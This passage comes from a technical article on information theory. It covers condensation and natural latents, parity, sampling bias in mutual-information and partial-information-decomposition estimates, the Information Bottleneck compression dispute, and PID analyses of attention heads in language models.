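The agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same variables. For each S, L_S and the latents of all larger sets that contain S form a bundle, and each condensation's bundle determines the other's. The individual latents need not match. In Kirchner's example, the latent for word 1 could be the choice between the two words or the word itself. Both have 1 bit of entropy once the topic is known, and both give the same bundle when combined with the topic.

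### Clusters, dice and imperfect scores

In a larger example, 36 points in the plane fall into four clusters, which form two groups of nearby clusters. All the clusters have the same shape, which is one of three possible shapes. One model generates each point from all the previous ones. This is efficient for a question about the first point, but a question about the last requires reading all the points. Another model generates all 36 points from one long random vector, which is efficient only for a question about all of them.

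A better model stores the shape in a latent for all the points, each group's centre in a latent for that group and each cluster's centre in a latent for that cluster. It scores well for most questions. The remaining excess arises mainly because the points in a question only imprecisely reveal the relevant latents. Even one point shows roughly where its cluster lies, so condensation suits clusters.

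When one observation reveals much less, the conditioned score penalises questions about single variables. Eisenstat's *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) therefore proposes a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents, allows small departures from the required independence, and requires that L_S be nearly recoverable from any group containing more than a certain number of the variables in S. This is close to the condition Wentworth wanted for dogs.

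Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. One sum reveals little about either die, but enough sums reveal both biases. If two almost perfect condensations describe the same data, a small set of latents from one nearly determines each latent of the other. For the latents to match one to one, the sets for different latents must also not be too similar.

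That requirement fails for some ordinary scenes. In a picture, many of the same points carry information about both a tree's position and the shape of one of its branches. If the number of points needed to recover a latent is small, a sample from the branch may be too small to reveal the tree's position, but if the number is large, the theory may no longer separate the two latents. Eisenstat regards such cases as open problems, along with random walks, where two equally good hierarchies can divide the walk at different times.

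### From condensations to natural latents and back

Three results from 2026 relate the two theories. In each, a condensation has error ε if no question takes more than ε bits above its minimum to answer.

A condensation provides a weak natural latent over any group B of observed variables. This natural latent is the bundle of all latents whose sets contain at least two members of B. If any one member is left out, each of those sets still contains another, so the remaining members determine the bundle to within ε bits. Any other latent that affects B concerns only one member, and the total correlation among the members given the bundle is at most ε.

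The bundle becomes a strong natural latent if B has no lower-level structure, meaning the latents whose sets contain all of B nearly determine the rest of the bundle. Each member of B reveals those latents on its own. In the clustering example, the condition holds approximately for points from one cluster but not for points from several.

In the other direction, a natural latent L gives a condensation. Assign L to the set of all observed variables, assign each Xi to its own set {i} and leave the other latents constant. The score is then

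score(A) = H(L) + Σ H(Xi|L), summed over i in A,

which exceeds H(X_A) by exactly H(L|X_A) plus the total correlation that remains in A given L. These are at most the redundancy error and the mediation error, so errors of ε each give a condensation with an error of at most 2ε. The rule that two exact natural latents determine each other is then a special case of the agreement theorem, because no larger set contains the set of all variables.

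The dyadic distribution has three fair bits, and each pair of variables shares one of them. No natural latent covers all three variables, but storing each bit in a separate latent for the pair that shares it gives a perfect condensation. The triadic distribution has the same entropies but no perfect condensation. If S, the bit all three variables share, is stored in a latent for all three and the remaining bits A, B and A XOR B are stored separately, answering a question about all three variables takes 4 bits instead of 3.

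### Parity

The extra bit in the triadic distribution comes from XOR, which is easier to examine alone. Let the observed variables be two fair bits, X1 and X2, and their XOR, X3.

| Latents | X1 | X2 | X3 | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, H(X_A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each bit in its own set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X1 in {1,3} and X2 in {2,3} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (X1,X2) in {1,2,3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

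For XOR, every arrangement of latents has at least one score above its minimum. Adding the scores for the three single variables, subtracting those for the three pairs and adding the score for all three leaves only H(L₁₂₃), the entropy of the latent for all three variables. If every score were at its minimum, the same sum would be the co-information, so a perfect condensation would need H(L₁₂₃) to equal the co-information. For Kirchner's three words, the co-information is 1 bit, which is the topic. For XOR it is −1 bit, which H(L₁₂₃) cannot equal because entropy is never negative.

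The excess bits for the three single variables and for all three together must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these four questions has an excess of at least a quarter of a bit. Demski gives the same explanation for why some systems cannot be condensed even approximately.

The inefficiency is easier to tolerate for long strings. Take 1,001 fair bits that are random except that the number of ones is always even. Storing each bit separately takes no more space than necessary for any smaller group of them, but the full string takes 1,001 bits instead of 1,000. This supports another commenter's reply to Ruthenis, that a theory can ignore synergy and accept a slightly worse approximation. But then none of the latents represents the constraint that connects the bits. Parity is also missing from the latents when the bits are fully independent, even though storing them separately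 is then optimal.

Parity can still be a shared concept if the observed variables are larger. Suppose four fair bits are constrained so that the first two have the same parity as the last two. If each bit is a separate variable, any three are independent, so no latent recoverable from a single bit explains anything. If each pair is one variable, the common parity is an exact natural latent, because each pair determines it and the pairs are independent given it. Storing the parity for both pairs, plus one more bit for each, gives a perfect condensation. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes the benefit of condensation as the ability to answer typical questions from a small part of the information. Here, whether the parity is part of that information depends on how someone grouped the four bits beforehand, and the agreement theorem applies only to agents who grouped them the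 same way.

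## Estimating these quantities from data

Every value so far was computed from a known joint distribution, but a dataset is only a finite sample from an unknown one. The simplest approach is the plug-in estimate, which uses the observed frequencies in the formulas as if they were the true probabilities.

### Dependence that is not there

Two independent variables rarely look exactly independent in a sample, because some pairs of values come up more often than expected and others less often. Mutual information can't be negative, so these accidents don't cancel out, and the plug-in estimate is too high on average. If X has |X| values and Y has |Y| values, N samples of independent variables give an estimate of about

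(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For two independent variables with 100 values each and 10,000 samples, the formula gives 99 × 99 / 13,863 = 0.71 bits, which is more than the noisy copy's true mutual information of 0.531 bits. The formula is a large-sample approximation and is slightly too low here, because the table of pairs has as many cells as there are samples. If all values are equally likely, the average estimate is about 0.81 bits. With a million samples, the average estimate falls to 0.007 bits.

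The problem is worst when no value repeats, as with continuous measurements recorded to many decimal places. Each observed x then occurs with only one y, so the plug-in estimate is log₂ N bits regardless of the true value, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 samples.

### How much a sample can guarantee

A better estimator can reduce the bias, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on what any estimator can guarantee. Suppose a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96 per cent. For 10,000 samples this limit is 34 bits, and a guarantee of 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ samples.

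The proof uses entropy, which is never smaller than mutual information for discrete variables. Suppose we draw N samples from a distribution with very many rare values. We can build a second distribution that keeps the most common values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over others, with about 150N² values in all. In N samples from either distribution, the rare values will almost certainly not repeat, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. The second distribution has an entropy of at most ln(150N²), or about 2 ln N + 5 nats. A method that is valid for every distribution must also be valid for this one, so it cannot report more than this maximum.

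MINE, a variational estimator that Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a network to give high scores to real pairs (x,y) and low scores to shuffled ones. Its lower bound on mutual information is the average score of the real pairs minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of the shuffled pairs. One rare shuffled pair with a very high score can dominate the second average, and a sample will often miss it. McAllester and Stratos show that any bound allowing for such a pair cannot exceed ln N nats, where N is the sample size. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

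Nearest-neighbour estimators estimate mutual information without bins. The standard version, from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger in 2004, finds the distance from each sample to its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, then counts the samples within that distance in X alone and in Y alone. Fewer such samples indicate stronger dependence. This works well for a few dimensions and moderate dependence, but the estimate can't exceed about ln N nats, where N is the number of samples.

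An estimator can avoid the limit by assuming a particular family of distributions, but its accuracy then depends on that assumption. McAllester and Stratos suggest fitting one model to X and another to X given Y, then subtracting the second estimated entropy from the first. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but they report that it gives realistic estimates when the mutual information is large.

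### Compression in neural networks

A long dispute about neural networks shows how a finding can result from the estimator used. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the Information Bottleneck to study training. They trained small networks on 12-bit inputs, of which there are 4,096, and tracked I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer T. Each unit had a tanh output between −1 and 1, and they divided that range into 30 bins. Both quantities rose early in training, then I(X;T) fell during a second, much longer phase. They interpreted this fall as the network forgetting irrelevant details of the input, and argued that it explains why deep networks generalise to new data.

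In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe and colleagues reported that the second phase depends on the activation function. They found compression with tanh but generally not with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. They also found networks that generalised well without compressing.

The mechanism appears even in a single unit, which multiplies its input by a weight w that grows during training. Suppose the input is equally likely to be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5.

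| Unit and bins | Measured I(X;T) at w = 1 | Measured I(X;T) at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, 30 bins | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| tanh, 100 bins | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| ReLU, bins of width 0.5 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

At w = 4, the two positive inputs give tanh outputs of 0.964 and 0.99999. These fall into the same bin with 30 bins, but into different bins with 100. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights only push its outputs further apart.

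The unit adds no noise, so its true output still identifies the input in both tanh rows. If a noiseless layer gives every input a different output, I(X;T) equals H(X) throughout training, and for continuous inputs it is typically infinite. Any measured fall then comes from the binning. In 2019, Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) meaningful by adding a little noise to each unit. They concluded that the earlier measurements had tracked how tightly the outputs cluster, which is a real property of the network but not the mutual information.

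Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen avoided the estimation problem in 2022 by training networks whose units can take only a limited number of values, which let them compute the information exactly. They confirmed that, for the same network, one way of binning could support the original claims while another contradicted them. When they computed the information exactly, the output layer compressed in every experiment, but compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function.

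So compression can happen during training, but it doesn't happen in every network, and nobody has shown that it generally causes networks to generalise. Anyone who claims that a layer compresses its input also needs to specify the noise level or resolution.

### Sampling error in the other measures

Rare errors can eliminate Gács-Körner common information, so a single mislabelled sample from the shared bit can reduce the estimate from 1 bit to 0. Too little data can make the estimate too high, because some possible pairs may not appear in the sample. In the noisy copy with p = 0.1, 20 samples have a 12 per cent chance of containing no flipped pair, and the estimate is then close to 1 bit although the true value is 0. If no value repeats among N samples, each sample forms its own component and the estimate is log₂ N bits.

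Wyner's common information changes continuously with the distribution, so its plug-in estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. But the estimate is never smaller than the plug-in mutual information, so it is at least 0.8 bits in the example with two independent 100-valued variables.

Sampling noise moves the end point of the Information Bottleneck curve. In a sample from the shared bit, the frequencies of Y will differ slightly between A = 0 and A = 1, so every x appears to give a different forecast of Y. The minimal sufficient statistic then appears to be all of X and to contain 2 bits instead of 1. The height of the curve barely changes, so a T just short of the end point is still a good approximation to S.

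For a candidate natural latent L, the plug-in estimate of the mediation error tends to be too high, because each value of L has its own small table of X1 and X2, in which some dependence appears by chance. The estimate of the deterministic redundancy error H(L|X1) tends to be too low, because a small sample makes L look more predictable from X1 than it is.

PID atoms are calculated by adding and subtracting information estimates, so errors in any of those estimates can affect them. For example, suppose two neurons each fire one to four times, with equal probability, regardless of which of two stimuli an animal sees. With 100 samples, the bias formula gives 0.022 bits of apparent information for each neuron and 0.108 bits for the pair. The redundancy can't exceed the information from one neuron, so it is at most 0.022 bits on average. The synergy is at least 0.108 − 2 × 0.022, or about 0.065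 bits, even though neither neuron's firing depends on the stimulus.

### A benchmark of synergy estimates

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied this imbalance by simulating neurons with known PID atoms, repeating each simulation 100 times and comparing the average estimate with the truth. For BROJA with k values per source and m values of the target, the synergy's bias grows as mk²/N, while the redundancy's bias grows at most as mk/N. They differ because synergy requires the joint distribution of both sources with the target, whereas BROJA's redundancy requires only the joint distribution of each source with the target. The researchers found the same pattern with I_min and with minimum mutual information, a cruder measure that sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y).

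They tested three corrections for discrete data:

- Extrapolation repeats the estimate on half and a quarter of the data, then uses the trend to predict the value for unlimited data.
- Shuffle subtraction pairs the sources with randomly reordered targets and subtracts the information that remains.
- The merged correction takes a weighted combination of the first two, whose remaining errors tend to have opposite signs.

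All three worked well when N was above 4mk², which is 256 samples for variables with four values each. The merged correction often worked with fewer samples. With 512 samples, it stayed accurate for up to six values per variable, while the uncorrected estimate was accurate only for two values.

The corrections made a large difference on recordings from real neurons.

| Recordings | Pairs of neurons | Synergy removed, relative to the corrected value |
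|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex | 6,209 | about 60% |
| Mouse hippocampus | 36,158 | about 200% |
| Monkey auditory cortex | 83 | about 800% |

In both auditory datasets, synergy exceeded redundancy in the uncorrected estimates but not in the corrected ones. Lorenz and colleagues also analysed brain activity recorded before a stimulus appeared, which can't carry information about the stimulus. The uncorrected discrete estimates from three visual areas still showed clear synergy, which the corrections removed. I_min, BROJA and the other measures may define synergy differently, but none of them removes the need for bias correction.

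### Gaussian and flow-based estimators

A nearest-neighbour method can estimate the three mutual informations in the PID equations, which are enough to compute the atoms with the minimum mutual information measure. BROJA also requires minimising over joint distributions, so for continuous data most researchers assume the variables are Gaussian, in which case the covariance matrix determines every atom.

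Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, remove the need for an optimiser even when the target has many components. They choose directions in the target space in which the uncertainty left by X1 and the uncertainty left by X2 can be compared one direction at a time. If λᵢ is the variance that X2 leaves in direction i divided by the variance that X1 leaves, then

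U1 = ½ Σ log₂ λᵢ, summed over the directions with λᵢ above 1,

and U2 is the corresponding sum of −½ log₂ λᵢ over the directions with λᵢ below 1. Each source's unique information thus comes from the directions in which it is the more accurate one. In the earlier example, X1 left a quarter of the variance of the first component and half that of the second, and X2 did the reverse. The ratios are 2 and ½, so each source has half a bit of unique information.

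Estimates from an exact formula still have sampling bias, though it can be small. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reports negligible bias from 500 samples upwards in a system with five sources, based on 100 trials at each of eight sample sizes. But the number of samples needed depends on the number of dimensions. Sheelo and colleagues analysed brain scans of eight people who each looked at about 9,000 images. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was a later visual area, with 2,813 to 3,704 measured points in total per person.

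| Estimate for the left target area, averaged over people | Total information (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 242.2 | 73.4 |
| Corrected | 115.1 | 23.6 |

Shuffling the target so that it no longer matched the images still left an uncorrected total of 127.2 bits. The correction brought every atom in the shuffled data to within about 1 bit of zero. The correction requires dozens of repeated estimates. These took 14.5 minutes for the whole study, compared with a projected 21 days using an earlier iterative method.

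The corrected figures should still be read with caution. Lorenz and colleagues recommend at least four times as many samples as dimensions for Gaussian PID, and each of the eight people had at most 3.5 times as many. Without the Gaussian assumption, McAllester and Stratos's limit implies that 9,841 images could guarantee only about 34 bits, so most of the 115 bits depends on that assumption. Sheelo and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of speed, not as neuroscience.

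For data that aren't Gaussian, *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) first transforms each variable with a normalising flow, a neural network that computes an invertible function. Invertible transformations leave mutual information and BROJA's atoms unchanged. The flows are trained to make each source jointly Gaussian with the target, so that the Gaussian method can be applied. The paper acknowledges that a poor fit introduces bias and that errors can grow when data are scarce. Some pairs can't be made Gaussian at all. If X1 and Y are single numbers and X1 determines the size of Y but not its sign, the distribution of Y given X1 has two separate peaks, and stretching or squeezing the two scales can't merge them.

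### Synergy between attention heads

Several recent studies apply PID to the internal parts of language models. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. They ran Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on prompts from six kinds of task and recorded the length of each head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used expert modules instead of heads.

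They then measured, for every pair of heads, the information that the two current values carry about the two values at the next token. Integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID to several targets, splits this information into 16 atoms. Persistent synergy is information that the two heads carry only jointly, both now and at the next token. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries on its own at both times. Each head's score is its rank for average synergy minus its rank for average redundancy.

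The middle layers scored as mostly synergistic, and the early and late layers as mostly redundant. In the one model with saved checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. Reinforcement learning also worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the other half or a random half, with five runs of each. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference.

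How much of this is synergy depends on the redundancy measure. The paper gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the same study as using minimum mutual information. Rosas co-wrote both papers. Both measures compare the amount of information and not its content, so they can assign synergy to independent heads. Suppose two heads are independent, and each one's value is a fair bit that stays the same at the next token. The pair's future is then a two-bit copy of its present, to which both measures assign 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Solving the equations for all 16 atoms gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. With BROJA's redundancy, both atoms are zero.

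A high score could therefore mean that a head does something steady that few other heads do. Damaging such heads would also hurt performance more than damaging heads with many near-duplicates. The interventions are good evidence that the ranking finds important heads, but weaker evidence that these heads matter because they combine information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no comparison with a second redundancy measure, which would help separate the two explanations. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by the difference between the same two atoms, so either explanation could also apply to its scores.

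Riedl and Rosas accept that no PID measure is best for every purpose. They describe an experiment in which Riedl looked for synergy in groups of ten language-model agents. The agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The evidence for synergy held up with two redundancy measures, and in a comparison designed to account for each agent repeating its own past behaviour.

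*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a different score. It scores a pair of attention heads by their mutual information, and a triple by its joint information minus the sum of its pair scores. Every triple it computed had a negative score, which it reports as redundancy. However, in one model's first layer, the pair scores are all close to 6.215 nats, which is ln 500. A plug-in estimate gives this value for any two variables whose values never repeat across 500 samples. If joint information means total correlation, the same estimate would give every triple a score of 2 ln 500 − 3 ln 500 = −ln 500, regardless of how the heads are related. The reported redundancy may therefore come from the estimator.

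Some studies of models that handle both images and text use "redundant" in a different sense from PID. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) calls a head redundant if replacing its output barely changes the layer's result, and also if the head's information barely changes when the model receives an image or text. Neither test measures whether two sources supply the same information about a target, as PID redundancy does. The paper reports that leaving out the first test changes how it classifies the remaining heads.

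### A data test for natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell proposed a way to look for stochastic natural latents in data in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One searches a dataset for three variables A, B and C, each of which mediates between the other two:

I(A;B|C) = I(A;C|B) = I(B;C|A) = 0.

If we treat C as a latent over A and B, the first of these is its mediation error and the other two are its stochastic redundancy errors. The test needs no search for a hidden variable, because an observed variable serves as the latent. The next step after finding such a triple would be to work out the deterministic constraint that links its three variables.

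Three independent variables pass the test trivially, so we must also require that the variables share information. Three variables that each contain the same bit S and a private coin flip pass exactly. XOR fails because any two of its variables have 1 bit of mutual information given the third. For three readings of a hidden fair bit, each wrong with probability 0.1, the result depends on the tolerance, since each pair has 0.320 bits of mutual information, which falls to 0.091 bits given the third reading.

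Sampling makes the test harder to pass. For three variables with ten values each, a plug-in estimate of each error from 10,000 samples is too high by up to about 0.06 bits, so even a perfect triple would appear to have errors. Also, 1,000 variables form about 166 million triples, and some will look better than they are by chance, so a search would have to confirm its best triples on separate data. Wentworth and Lorell don't report running the test on a dataset in their post, and nobody else appears to have published such a test.
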